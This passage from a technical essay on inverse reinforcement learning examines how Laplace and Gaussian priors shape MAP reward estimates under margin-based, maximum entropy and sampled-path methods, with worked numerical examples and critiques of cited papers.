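| Optimal agent, 0-or-1 likelihood | always (0, 0) |

So the theorem fails on all three readings, at least as a statement about the same estimate at every strength of the prior.

One can make it true by choosing the likelihood to suit. Let M(r) be the sum of the smallest margins in the program, and let the likelihood be proportional to exp(cM(r)) wherever the observed policy is optimal and 0 elsewhere. With a Laplace prior cut off at R_max, the log-posterior is

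cM(r) − ‖r‖₁/b + constant,

and dividing by c gives the program with λ = 1/(cb).

However, exp(cM(r)) isn't the probability of any behaviour. If exactly one policy is optimal under a reward, all other policies have likelihood 0. The probabilities of all policies must add up to 1, so normalising the likelihood gives the optimal policy probability 1 regardless of its margin.

I think the margin belongs in the prior. M(r) measures how far the best action in each state is ahead of the next-best, and an observer who knows T and γ can compute it for any reward before seeing the agent do anything. The program is then exactly the MAP estimate for an agent that always acts optimally, under a prior proportional to

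exp(cM(r) − ‖r‖₁/b) on rewards within the bounds.

This prior puts more probability on sparse rewards that make the right action obvious. It is coherent but slightly odd, because it depends on the world as well as on the agent. The prior over the same person's rewards would be different in a building with different corridors. It is not a Laplace prior, under which the reward entries are independent.

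### A Gaussian prior and its nearest fitting reward

Qiao and Beling combine their Gaussian prior on the state rewards with the 0-or-1 likelihood. The MAP estimate then solves a quadratic program, which is to minimise the prior's penalty

½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to m(s, a) > 0 for every alternative action, with upper and lower limits on each reward. The constraints are linear and the objective is a convex bowl, so there is no danger of getting stuck at a lower peak of the posterior. The program needs an action for every state. Where the observer has not seen one, Qiao and Beling suggest, as a naive approach, averaging the transition probabilities over all the possible actions.

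The posterior is the Gaussian prior truncated to the rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal. The MAP estimate is the remaining reward closest to the prior mean μ in Mahalanobis distance, using the prior covariance Σ. If μ already makes the behaviour optimal, the MAP estimate is μ, just as it was before the agent was observed. In the two-state world, for example, a prior mean of (0, 1) gives a MAP estimate of (0, 1).

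When the prior mean contradicts the behaviour, the estimate moves away from it only as far as needed to fit the behaviour. Suppose the observer expected the agent to like A, with μ = (1, 0) and equal variances. The nearest reward that satisfies y ≥ x is (0.5, 0.5), where both actions tie. If the observer is less sure about B and gives it a variance of 4 instead of 1, the estimate is (0.8, 0.8), because the less certain entry changes more. Both estimates are constant rewards, so they don't explain why the agent went to B. In larger worlds the estimate need not be constant, but it still lies on the boundary of the rewards that fit the behaviour, where some observed action is no better than an alternative.

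A prior mean of zero, the usual default, drives the estimate to the zero reward for every Σ. Qiao and Beling point out that r = 0 satisfies the optimality conditions when they are written with ≥, and take this as a sign that the problem needs some way of choosing a reward. A zero-mean Gaussian prior does not help with that choice. Their program uses strict inequalities, which exclude zero but not rewards arbitrarily close to it. In the two-state world, (−0.01, 0.01) gives a lower objective value than (−0.1, 0.1), and (−0.001, 0.001) gives a lower value than both, so no minimum exists, and software that treats > as ≥ will return zero.

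The usefulness of the quadratic program therefore depends on its prior mean. Given a serious guess at the reward, the program finds the smallest correction that makes the demonstrations optimal. Users without such a guess need another way to keep the solution away from zero.

### Requiring a margin of at least 1

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the zero reward with a stronger constraint. They minimise

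‖r‖₁ subject to m(s, a) ≥ 1 for every state s and every action a ≠ π(s).

The zero reward no longer qualifies because its margins are 0. Any reward that makes the observed policy strictly better than every alternative can be scaled up until it qualifies. The required margin of 1 only sets the scale, since requiring 5 would multiply the solution by 5. This formulation has no λ to tune and no bound on the reward.

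Each margin is linear in the reward r, so it can be written as F·r for some vector F. A world with n states and k actions gives n(k − 1) such vectors, which can be treated as points in n-dimensional space. A nonzero reward r fits the behaviour if and only if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to r, or on the plane itself. Finding a reward is therefore the same kind of problem as finding a separating plane in a support vector machine, a standard method for classifying data.

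Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three regimes, according to where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest convex shape containing them all:

| Position of the origin | Rewards that fit, according to Komanduru and Honorio |
|---|---|
| Inside the hull | Only the zero reward |
| On its boundary | Some nonzero rewards, but none makes the policy strictly optimal |
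| Outside the hull | Infinitely many, even ignoring scale, and some make the policy strictly optimal |

The top row can't happen with one reward per state. A constant reward has margins of zero and so fits any policy, as Choi and Kim observe. Every point therefore lies in the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), so the hull has no interior in n dimensions. The nearest real case is behaviour that only constant rewards can explain. In the two-state world, staying in A is optimal only if x ≥ y, and staying in B only if y ≥ x. An agent that always stays where it is gives the points (2, −2) and (−2, 2), with the origin halfway between them.

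The repaired program applies when the origin is outside the hull. Komanduru and Honorio measure how far outside it is with a number β, which I will call κ to avoid confusion with the β that describes the agent's consistency. κ is a margin that some reward with an L1 norm of 1 achieves against every alternative in every state. In the two-state world, κ can be as large as 1.

The L1 norm also protects against errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose the observer has to estimate T from samples, and the resulting vectors F̂ differ from the true F by at most ε in any entry. An entry-by-entry error of ε can change a margin by at most ε‖r‖₁. For the estimated reward r̂, whose estimated margins are at least 1, this gives

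F·r̂ ≥ 1 − ε‖r̂‖₁

We can also limit the size of r̂. The reward that achieves κ in the true world has margins of at least κ − ε in the estimated one, so dividing it by κ − ε gives a reward that satisfies the constraints. Its L1 norm is 1/(κ − ε), and r̂ can't be larger than that, because r̂ has the smallest L1 norm of all. Therefore

F·r̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(κ − ε),

which is at least 0 as long as ε ≤ κ/2. In that case the observed policy really is optimal under r̂ in the true world. This argument makes a case for the L1 norm without any belief that rewards are sparse or that a Laplace prior describes them. It also gives the observer a check to run afterwards. If ‖r̂‖₁ is below 1/ε, the answer is safe even if κ is unknown.

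How many samples does it take to make ε small enough? With probability at least 1 − δ, the result holds if the number of samples is at least

(64/(ακ²)) · [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ),

where every state is reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. Treating γ, κ, α and δ as fixed, this is of order n² log(nk). In the conference version, Komanduru and Honorio replace n by d, the largest number of states to which any one action can lead, so the order becomes d² log(nk). That is a large saving in a world like a board of squares, where a move leads to a handful of neighbouring squares at most. The number of samples grows as 1/κ², so a policy that is barely better than its alternatives is very expensive to explain reliably.

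Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on 30 random worlds with 5 states and 5 actions, and 30 with 7 states and 7 actions, all with γ = 0.1 and κ of about 0.0032. They estimated T from sampled paths, computed a reward, and counted a success if the observed policy was optimal under that reward in the true world. The repaired program's success rate reached 100% at slightly more samples than they had calculated as sufficient, while Ng and Russell's program had a much lower rate. In the 7-state worlds they compared it with Bayesian IRL under a Laplace prior, Gaussian process IRL and a game-theoretic method, all of which had much lower success rates.

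For the 5-state worlds, n² log(nk)/κ² is already about 8 million samples, and the full formula gives about 710 million with δ = 0.05, even if α takes its largest possible value of 1/5. The discount factor also makes the agents short-sighted, since a reward two steps away counts for only 1% of its value. The test is also unusual for a method of inferring rewards. The zero reward would always pass it, because its margins are never negative, and no one measured how close the inferred rewards were to a true reward.

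Within those limits the result is believable, and the constraints probably explain it. Ng and Russell's program allows a margin of zero in one state if that makes the margins larger elsewhere. A small error in T can then make that margin negative, so that the observed policy is no longer optimal. The repaired program keeps the margin positive in every state, which leaves it less sensitive to small errors.

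The solution of the repaired program is also the MAP estimate if the agent always acts optimally and the prior is a Laplace prior restricted to rewards whose best action has a margin of at least 1 in every state. The scale b doesn't affect the estimate because it only rescales the objective. Replacing the Laplace prior with a Gaussian one changes the objective to ‖r‖₂².

The two norms give different answers in the two-state world, where the constraint is y − x ≥ 1. The smallest possible L1 norm is 1, and every reward on the segment from (0, 1) to (−1, 0) achieves it. The ends of the segment are the residence reward and the equivalent penalty of 1 for each step in A. Which reward on the segment is returned depends on the software. The squared L2 norm has a single minimum at (−0.5, 0.5), which attributes the behaviour equally to liking B and disliking A. Nothing in the behaviour supports this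 even split, which results only from choosing the shortest vector that satisfies the constraint.

### Choi and Kim's unification

Choi and Kim extend the MAP interpretation to a range of earlier algorithms. They replace the softmax likelihood with a more general form,

P(D | r) ∝ exp(βf(D; r)),

where f is any measure of how well the reward r accounts for the behaviour D. Their Theorem 1 lists five algorithms, each with its own f and its own prior:

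| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories | The demonstrator's estimated value minus the best possible value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| Multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning | The smallest difference, over all features, between the value of the reward's optimal policy and the demonstrator's | Uniform |
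| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the predicted and observed choice probabilities, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The log-probability of the observed paths under a maximum entropy model | Uniform |

Only maximum margin planning has a Gaussian prior, and no algorithm in the list has a Laplace prior. The other four algorithms are maximum likelihood estimates within some bounds, each with a different likelihood. The entry for Ng and Russell is for a different algorithm than their linear program with the L1 penalty, so it is not evidence for or against Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 2.

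Under the general form, exp(−cost) can also be called a likelihood for any cost. It can serve as the probability of the behaviour only if its sum over all possible behaviours does not depend on r. Otherwise, it must be divided by that sum. The maximum entropy model meets this requirement because it starts from a normalised distribution over paths. Choi and Kim's value difference has the same problem as exp(cM(r)), because it scores a reward against the observed behaviour without specifying how probable other behaviour would have been.

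Their Gaussian entry also shows the pull towards zero again. With exact values, no demonstrator can do better than the best possible policy, so the difference between the two is at most zero, and the zero reward attains that maximum. A zero-mean Gaussian prior then selects it. Maximum margin planning avoids this through its loss function, which demands a larger lead over policies that depart further from the demonstration, and this is precisely the part that the equivalence leaves out. (The squared version needs a minus sign as well. Squaring makes every shortfall positive, so as printed a worse fit would have a higher likelihood.)

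Choi and Kim's experiments show how much the likelihood matters when the prior is the same. On the 24 × 24 board with one weight per square, maximum margin planning and their softmax MAP estimate with a Gaussian prior produced weights about equally far from the true ones, at L2 distances of 2.38 and 2.40. But the optimal policy for the maximum margin weights lost 13.72 in value compared with the demonstrator's, while the optimal policy for the softmax weights lost only 0.40. Choi and Kim attribute the larger loss to the small amount of data, 10 paths of 50 steps each.

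## Priors when demonstrations are noisy

If the observer allows for mistakes, the reward no longer has to make every observed action optimal. The zero reward also loses its advantage, because it predicts random behaviour and demonstrations are usually far from random. The prior now determines how closely the reward has to fit the demonstrations. In the maximum entropy model, this trade-off has a simple, exact form.

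### The maximum entropy model

Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. A path τ is a sequence of states and actions. Its feature counts f(τ) are the sums of the features φ(s, a) along the way, with later steps discounted if the reward is. For a reward linear in features, the total reward of a path is w·f(τ), and the model is

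P(τ | w) = q(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

Here q(τ) is the probability of the path τ under a baseline behaviour, such as acting at random, and Z(w) is the sum of q(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) over all possible paths. The consistency β does not appear separately because it is included in w.

The formula follows from the maximum entropy principle. Suppose the observer knows only the demonstrator's average feature counts, for example how often it crosses a bridge. Many distributions over paths have the same averages, and the principle is to choose the one closest to the baseline q, measured by the relative entropy Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/q(τ)). That distribution has the exponential form above, and the weights that match the averages are the maximum likelihood estimate.

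With n demonstrated paths and average feature counts f̄, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

n [w·f̄ − log Z(w)]

Differentiating log Z gives

∂ log Z / ∂wᵢ = Σ_τ fᵢ(τ) q(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w) = E_w[fᵢ],

the average count of feature i that the model predicts. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

n (f̄ᵢ − E_w[fᵢ]),

or n times the gap between the observed and the expected count. The ten-choice example was the case of a single feature, where the slope was k − n p(w).

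The path model is exact only in worlds without chance. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an approximation to a more complex distribution. Where outcomes are random, the exponential factor makes lucky paths more probable, as if the agent could influence its luck. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, list a "causal" version separately. That version is the softmax agent with a soft Q-function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, compute it backwards from the last step of a finite task:

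Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) log Σ_a′ exp(Q_{t+1}(s′, a′))

Both versions assign any given path the same probability when actions have deterministic outcomes, there is no discounting, and the baseline weights all paths equally.

### What each prior leaves unmatched

Maximum likelihood closes every gap. A prior leaves some of them open, and setting the slope of the log-posterior to zero shows how far. Under a Gaussian prior,

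f̄ᵢ − E_w[fᵢ] = wᵢ/(nσ²)

Each leftover gap is proportional to its weight. Under a Laplace prior the condition depends on the sign of the weight:

f̄ᵢ − E_w[fᵢ] = 1/(nb) if wᵢ > 0

f̄ᵢ − E_w[fᵢ] = −1/(nb) if wᵢ < 0

|f̄ᵢ − E_w[fᵢ]| ≤ 1/(nb) if wᵢ = 0

No gap exceeds the tolerance 1/(nb), and a weight can be non-zero only if its gap equals the tolerance. The third line allows a range because |wᵢ| has a corner at zero, where its slope can take any value from −1 to 1.

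Suppose an agent makes ten trips to work. It can cross a bridge or not, and walk through a park or not, which gives four routes, all equally likely under the baseline. It crosses the bridge on nine trips and walks through the park on six, and the reward has one weight for each. With σ = 1 and b = 0.5, the Laplace tolerance is 0.2:

| | Bridge: weight | Bridge: gap | Park: weight | Park: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
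| Maximum likelihood | 2.20 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1.24 | 0.124 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
| Laplace, b = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each of the two gaps is a tenth of its weight under the Gaussian prior. Under the Laplace prior, the park's gap of 0.1 is within the tolerance, so the estimate treats the extra park trip as chance.

Multiplying each gap by its weight and adding up gives the difference between the average reward of the demonstrated paths and the average reward of the paths the model predicts:

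w·(f̄ − E_w[f]) = ‖w‖₁/(nb) for Laplace, and ‖w‖₂²/(nσ²) for Gaussian

This difference is never negative, so a penalised model predicts an agent that earns slightly less estimated reward than the observed agent. In the example, the shortfall under the Laplace prior is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 per trip.

### Relaxing the demand for an exact match

The same Laplace estimate comes out of a problem with no prior in it. Suppose the observer looks for the distribution P closest to the baseline, but asks only that its feature counts come near the observed ones:

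minimise Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/q(τ)) subject to |E_P[fᵢ] − f̄ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i

Each feature has an upper and a lower limit, and a Lagrange multiplier puts a price on each. P can't be at both limits of the same feature at once if εᵢ is positive, so a single number wᵢ can hold both prices, positive for one limit and negative for the other. Solving for P gives the exponential form again. Substituting it back leaves the dual problem, which is to maximise

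w·f̄ − log Z(w) − Σᵢ εᵢ|wᵢ|

Multiplying this expression by n gives the log-posterior under a Laplace prior with scale bᵢ = 1/(nεᵢ) for each weight. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints, so a weight is zero when P satisfies its constraint with room to spare.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, prove a general version. They allow any closed convex cost on the feature averages, and a theorem called Fenchel duality turns it into a penalty on the weights. Four cases, with the penalty per demonstration, are:

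| Demand on the feature counts | Penalty on the weights | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | None | Uniform, without bounds |
| Each gap at most εᵢ | Σ εᵢ\|wᵢ\| | Laplace, bᵢ = 1/(nεᵢ) |
| A cost of nσ²/2 times the sum of squared gaps | ‖w‖₂²/(2nσ²) | Gaussian |
| The vector of gaps has length at most ε | ε‖w‖₂ | Proportional to exp(−nε‖w‖₂) |

Dudík and colleagues credit the second row to Kazama and Tsujii (2003), and the third to Chen and Rosenfeld (2000) and Lebanon and Lafferty (2001). Altun and Smola (2006) independently found the link to Bayesian estimation in *Unifying Divergence Minimization and Statistical Inference via Convex Duality*. They prove a general result about divergences and show, as a special case, that the dual of approximate maximum entropy estimation is MAP estimation.

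Dudík and colleagues wanted to map where bird species live from records of sightings, often a hundred or fewer per species. Their work did not involve rewards, but their argument for relaxing the constraints carries over well to IRL. An average over a small sample almost never equals the true average, so even the true distribution would not match the sample averages exactly. Requiring an exact match therefore forces the model to fit sampling noise.

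They also prove a guarantee for the L1 penalty. If the features lie between 0 and 1, the fitted model's expected log loss on new data exceeds that of the best weight vector w\* by at most an amount of order

‖w\*‖₁ √(log d / n),

with high probability, where d is the number of features. Doubling the number of features barely changes this bound. In IRL, it would apply to predictions of new paths in the same world. Two quite different weight vectors can predict the same paths, so the bound says little about whether the inferred reward is the right one.

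Shehab and colleagues also relax their constraints when they must estimate the demonstrator's policy from a finite sample. Their priors favour rewards that rarely change over time, or that combine few features, instead of rewards with small entries.

### How wide the tolerance should be

If the tolerance is meant to absorb sampling error, it should shrink at the same rate, 1/√n. Under a Laplace prior with fixed scale b, the tolerance is 1/(nb), which shrinks faster. To match the sampling error, b would have to fall as 1/√n. This is a natural way to allow for noisy averages, although it is odd for a prior to narrow as the amount of data grows.

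Boularias and colleagues set their tolerances this way, with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expectation:

εᵢ = √(−ln(1 − δ)/(2n)) · (1 − γ^{H+1})/(1 − γ) · (max fᵢ − min fᵢ),

where H is the length of a path and the last factor is the range of the feature in a single step. That factor solves a practical problem. If someone records a feature in minutes instead of hours, its counts grow sixtyfold, and a fixed tolerance would suddenly be sixty times stricter. Here the tolerance grows with the counts.

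δ has to be the confidence level, such as 0.95, because a larger δ widens the tolerance in the formula. Boularias and colleagues instead describe δ as a bound on the probability of a large error.

The tolerances can also be far too wide. For ten demonstrations of 40 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.95, a feature that is either 0 or 1 gets a tolerance of about 13. A car that crosses a finish line once adds at most 1 to the count for finishing, so the gap could never reach 13 and the weight on finishing would be zero. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a feature that is present at every step on some paths and absent throughout on others, so its bound is too loose for rare events. Boularias and colleagues recovered a good reward from demonstrations of this size in one experiment, so their actual tolerances were presumably much smaller.

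### Learning from sampled paths

The gradient requires the expected counts E_w[f], and in a large or continuous world no one can add up all the paths. Relative entropy IRL, the method of Boularias and colleagues, estimates them from paths that the observer samples with some policy π. Each sampled path gets the weight

ω(τ) = (U(τ)/π(τ)) exp(w·f(τ)),

where U(τ) and π(τ) are the probabilities of the path's actions under the baseline and the sampling policy. The weighted average of f(τ) approximates E_w[f]. The transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the method doesn't need T at all.

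Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL on three problems, each with ten demonstrations. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, it led to nearly optimal driving, as did a maximum entropy method that first estimated the transition function T from samples. A maximum margin method that had to relearn a policy at every step did worse. In a 50 × 50 gridworld with random starting points, the estimate of T was poor, and the maximum entropy method missed the high reward at the goal. Relative entropy IRL found a reward similar to the true one with only ten sampled paths.

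The third problem was the children's game of ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it. Boularias and colleagues recorded human movements and described them with 290 features, far more than the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 sampled paths, the learned reward led to a catch every time across three runs, but the search for a movement began from slightly altered recordings of successful human catches, which made the task easier. The three tests show that the method works, but not how much the tolerance contributes, because none included a run with exact matching.

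Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, take another route to continuous problems with path-integral IRL. They infer a cost, which is a negative reward, and use an L1 penalty to select features. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, explain how it works. For each demonstration i, the observer draws smooth random variations of the path and minimises

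Σᵢ [w·fᵢ + log Σ_s exp(−w·f_{i,s})] + λ‖w‖₁,

where f_{i,s} are the feature counts of variation s and λ is 1/b. (The demonstration has to be among the paths in the inner sum. Otherwise the ratio behind this formula can exceed 1, and the objective may have no minimum even with the penalty.) Because the comparison paths all lie near the demonstration, the demonstrator only has to be better than its neighbours, not the best in the world.

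Kalakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to choosing among the many arm postures that put a robot's hand in the same place, and to planning whole movements for grasping. They report that it outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. The Autonomous Motion Department's *inverse optimal control* page shows an example of such data, in which a person guides the robot's arm by hand to grasp a flashlight.

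Sampling makes a penalty more necessary. Without one, the estimate is infinite whenever some weights give the demonstration a higher reward than every sampled alternative. This is more likely with a small sample, which may not include a path whose reward under those weights is at least as high as the demonstration's.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) compares the demonstration with only the most recent path its planner produced and shortened versions of that path. It adds both an L1 and a squared L2 penalty, but on the change Δw in each round instead of on the weights w. In Bayesian terms, each round has a prior centred on the current weights. Once the weights stop changing, the squared penalty no longer affects them, and the L1 penalty leaves a tolerance of only 10⁻⁶ in the paper's experiments.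 The final reward is therefore not shrunk towards zero, and it is not a MAP estimate under any fixed Laplace or Gaussian prior.

In three simulated worlds with 1, 4 and 5 obstacles, Mehrdad and colleagues' method converged in 6, 2 and 2 rounds, while path-integral IRL with 20 noisy paths failed to learn to avoid the obstacles. Their method also failed when they removed the penalties, the shortened paths and a check on each step all at once. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalties.

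### When there is only one peak

The second derivatives of log Z(w) form the covariance matrix of the feature counts. No combination of features can have a negative variance, so log Z is convex and the log-likelihood n[w·f̄ − log Z(w)] is concave, with no lower local maxima where a search could get stuck. The logarithms of the Laplace and Gaussian priors are concave too, so the log-posterior is also concave under either prior. A Gaussian prior gives exactly one MAP estimate, while a Laplace prior may allow ties, in which case the tied estimates form a single connected region.

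Concavity requires a reward that is linear in the weights. It still holds when a fixed set of sampled paths replaces the full sum in Z, although the location of the maximum then depends on which paths are sampled. For the causal version, the log-likelihood of the actions is concave if outcomes are certain and the observer sees each finite task to its end. With random outcomes, it may not be concave, because the transition frequencies in a small sample may differ from their expected values. Replacing log Z with the expected soft value of the starting state restores concavity.

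The softmax likelihood built on Q\*, which Choi and Kim use, lacks this guarantee. Its logarithm is

log P(D | r) = Σₜ [βQ\*(sₜ, aₜ) − log Σ_a exp(βQ\*(sₜ, a))]

For a fixed policy π, Q^π is linear in the reward r. Q\* is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex in r, as Choi and Kim prove. The log of the sum of exponentials is convex too, so the log-likelihood is one convex function minus another, which can have almost any shape.

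The posterior can have two peaks, as in this small example. An agent can stay outside for a reward of 0 or enter a room with two exits, whose rewards x and y are unknown. Leaving the room ends the task. The value of entering is γ max(x, y), since an optimal agent would take the better exit. Let γ = 0.5 and β = 2, with a Gaussian prior of σ = 1 on both rewards, and suppose the agent enters on 8 of 10 occasions. If the observer can't see which exit the agent takes, the posterior has equal peaks at (0.90, 0) and (0, 0.90), because one good exit is enough to explain the behaviour and the prior favours a reward of 0 for the other.

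The posterior still has two peaks if the observer sees the agent take each exit four times. They lie at (0.70, 0.62) and (0.62, 0.70), so each favours one exit even though the agent took both equally often. Starting from equal rewards, raising x and lowering y by the same amount increases max(x, y). If the change is small enough, this improves the fit to the agent's decisions to enter by much more than it worsens the fit at the exits. In the maximum entropy model, with the same scaling and prior, the record consists of three paths with frequencies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the posterior has only one peak, at (0.33, 0.33).

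Q\* also has a kink where the rewards are equal, because the optimal policy switches from one exit to the other. Choi and Kim prove that Q\* is differentiable almost everywhere, so a gradient search will rarely land exactly on this kink, but it has to cross from one side to the other.

### Computing the MAP estimate

In the maximum entropy model with a Gaussian prior, ordinary gradient ascent finds the posterior's peak. The Laplace prior is harder to handle because its penalty has no derivative at zero, and some weights in the MAP estimate are often exactly zero. Boularias and colleagues use a subgradient that takes the slope of |wᵢ| at zero to be 1. In the trip example, this would push the park's weight from 0 to a negative value, and the next step would push it back up. With shrinking steps, the weight approaches zero but may never equal it.

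A proximal method handles the penalty separately from the likelihood:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. Compute the expected feature counts E_w[f]. In a small world, a backward pass gives the soft values and a forward pass gives the probability of visiting each state. In a large one, use sampled paths.
3. Take a step of size η along the gaps: zᵢ = wᵢ + η(f̄ᵢ − E_w[fᵢ]).
4. Move each zᵢ towards zero by η/(nb), stopping at zero if it would cross: wᵢ = sign(zᵢ) max(|zᵢ| − η/(nb), 0).
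5. Return to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

Step 4 is called soft-thresholding. For the ten trips, with b = 0.5 and η = 1, the first gaps are 0.4 for the bridge and 0.1 for the park. Step 4 subtracts 0.2, leaving 0.2 for the bridge and exactly 0 for the park. Further rounds take the bridge to 0.85 while the park stays at zero. A zero weight stays at zero only if its gap is within the tolerance, and a positive weight stops changing only when its gap equals the tolerance. The method can therefore stop only at a point that satisfies the Laplace conditions. For a Gaussian prior, step 4 becomes wᵢ = zᵢ/(1 + η/(nσ²)), which shrinks every weight by the same factor and makes none of them zero.

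Path-integral IRL uses another solution, the orthant-wise quasi-Newton method. Mainprice and colleagues explain that it searches one orthant at a time, a region where no weight changes sign. The L1 penalty is linear there, so a fast method for smooth functions can work until the search reaches the next boundary.

For the likelihood based on Q\*, each gradient requires an optimal policy for the current reward, which is expensive. Choi and Kim reduce the cost by storing policies for reuse:

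1. Choose an initial reward r, find an optimal policy π for it, and compute the linear inequalities that describe all rewards under which π is optimal. Store π with its inequalities.
2. Move r a small step up the gradient of the posterior.
3. Check whether the new r satisfies the inequalities of the current policy. If it does, keep that policy.
4. If not, look for a stored policy whose inequalities r does satisfy.
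5. If there is none, solve for a new optimal policy and store it with its inequalities.
6. Return to step 2 for a set number of rounds.

The shortcut works because Q\* is linear in r as long as the same policy stays optimal, so its derivatives don't change. Storing policies and gradients made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. Checking whether a stored policy is still optimal also takes computation, which may explain why the gain isn't larger. On a 24 × 24 board with four directions of movement, the inequalities for one policy form a matrix with about 5.3 million entries.

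Choi and Kim define the objective as the logarithm of the posterior, but their printed update uses the gradient of the posterior itself. An implementation should use the logarithm to avoid numerical underflow. In their experiments on such boards, each data set had 500 steps. Under a zero reward, 500 choices among four directions have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and ordinary floating-point numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

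The algorithm also assumes that the prior is differentiable, which is true of the Gaussian but not the Laplace. For a Laplace prior, step 2 can instead use the gradient of the log-likelihood alone and then soft-threshold the result. This keeps the exact zeros, but the search can still end at a lower peak. Running it from several starting points and keeping the reward with the highest posterior density reduces that risk. In the example with two exits, this would find both peaks, but they are equally high, so the posterior density would give no reason to choose one over the other.

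## When a Laplace prior sets rewards exactly to zero

For the ten trips to work, the Laplace prior gave the park a weight of exactly zero, while the Gaussian prior left it at 0.29. The two priors differ in how strongly they shrink a weight that is already close to zero.

### The threshold

The Laplace pull stays at 1/b however small rᵢ is, whereas the Gaussian pull, rᵢ/σ², fades away as rᵢ approaches zero. Let gᵢ be the slope of the log-likelihood at rᵢ = 0, with the other entries at their estimated values. Under a Laplace prior, a small step away from zero pays off only if

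|gᵢ| > 1/b.

If the log-likelihood is concave, as in the maximum entropy model, the Laplace estimate of rᵢ is zero whenever |gᵢ| ≤ 1/b, where gᵢ is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to rᵢ at rᵢ = 0, with the other rewards held at their estimates, and b is the scale of the prior. Without concavity, the posterior may have a higher peak away from zero, so this condition doesn't guarantee a zero estimate. Under a Gaussian prior centered at zero, any nonzero gᵢ moves the estimate away from zero.

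In the ten-choice example, the slope at w = 0 is k − 5. With b = σ = 1, the estimates are:

| Choices for option 1 | Maximum likelihood | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Six of ten is right at the threshold, so widening the Laplace prior to b = 1.1 would give an estimate of 0.04. The Gaussian estimate is zero only for an exactly even split.

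In a sequential problem, whether one reward is set to zero depends on the other rewards. With one reward per state in the maximum entropy model, gᵢ is the number of visits to state i minus the number the model predicts. Suppose an agent keeps walking down a hallway to a kitchen. If every reward is zero, the model underestimates visits to both the hallway and the kitchen. Once the kitchen has a positive reward, the model also predicts most of the walks down the hallway, so the hallway's reward can stay at zero.

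If b is fixed, more data makes zero estimates rarer, even when the true reward is zero. An agent that is indifferent between the two options picks option 1 four, five or six times out of ten with probability 66%, and the Laplace estimate with b = 1 is then zero. With 100 choices, only 49, 50 or 51 picks of option 1 give zero, and the probability falls to 24%. With 1,000 choices it is 8%. To keep the probability of a zero estimate near 95%, 1/b has to grow roughly as √n, where n is the number of choices. But a b this small also shrinks the estimates of rewards that aren't zero. If an agent picks option 1 in 800 of 1,000 choices, the estimate is 1.20, compared with 1.39 without a prior.

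### What the vector lists

Whether a reward is sparse depends on how the observer parameterizes it. Choi and Kim's 24 × 24 board is divided into 36 regions of 16 squares. If one region has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, the L1 norm is 1 with one weight per region, 16 with one reward per square, and 64 with one reward per state-action pair. For the same b, the penalty on the same reward therefore varies by a factor of 64.

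The number of zeros can depend heavily on whether the Laplace prior is placed on the rewards of individual squares or on feature weights. For example, a reward on a grid of 576 squares might fall steadily with distance from a charging station. If distance is a feature, this reward needs only one nonzero weight, but if each square has its own reward, 575 of them are nonzero. A Laplace prior on square rewards assumes that few places matter to the agent, while one on feature weights assumes that few properties of places matter.

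Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems in which most states have negligible rewards. Both priors make small rewards more probable than large ones, but only the Laplace prior gives a MAP estimate with many exact zeros.

Demonstrators can also share a small number of reward functions. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), each trajectory has its own weight vector, and a Dirichlet process prior makes it likely that several trajectories have exactly the same one. The distinct vectors come from a standard Gaussian, which doesn't encourage weights of exactly zero.

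### Rewards that rarely change

Shehab and colleagues look for sparsity in time. Their agent has a task of H steps, and its reward may be different at every step. It might explore at first, then get thirsty and head for water, then go home. Allowing for this makes the reward even more ambiguous. If π_t is the agent's softmax policy at step t, with β = 1 and soft Q-values, every reward that produces it has the form

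r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) ν_{t+1}(s′),

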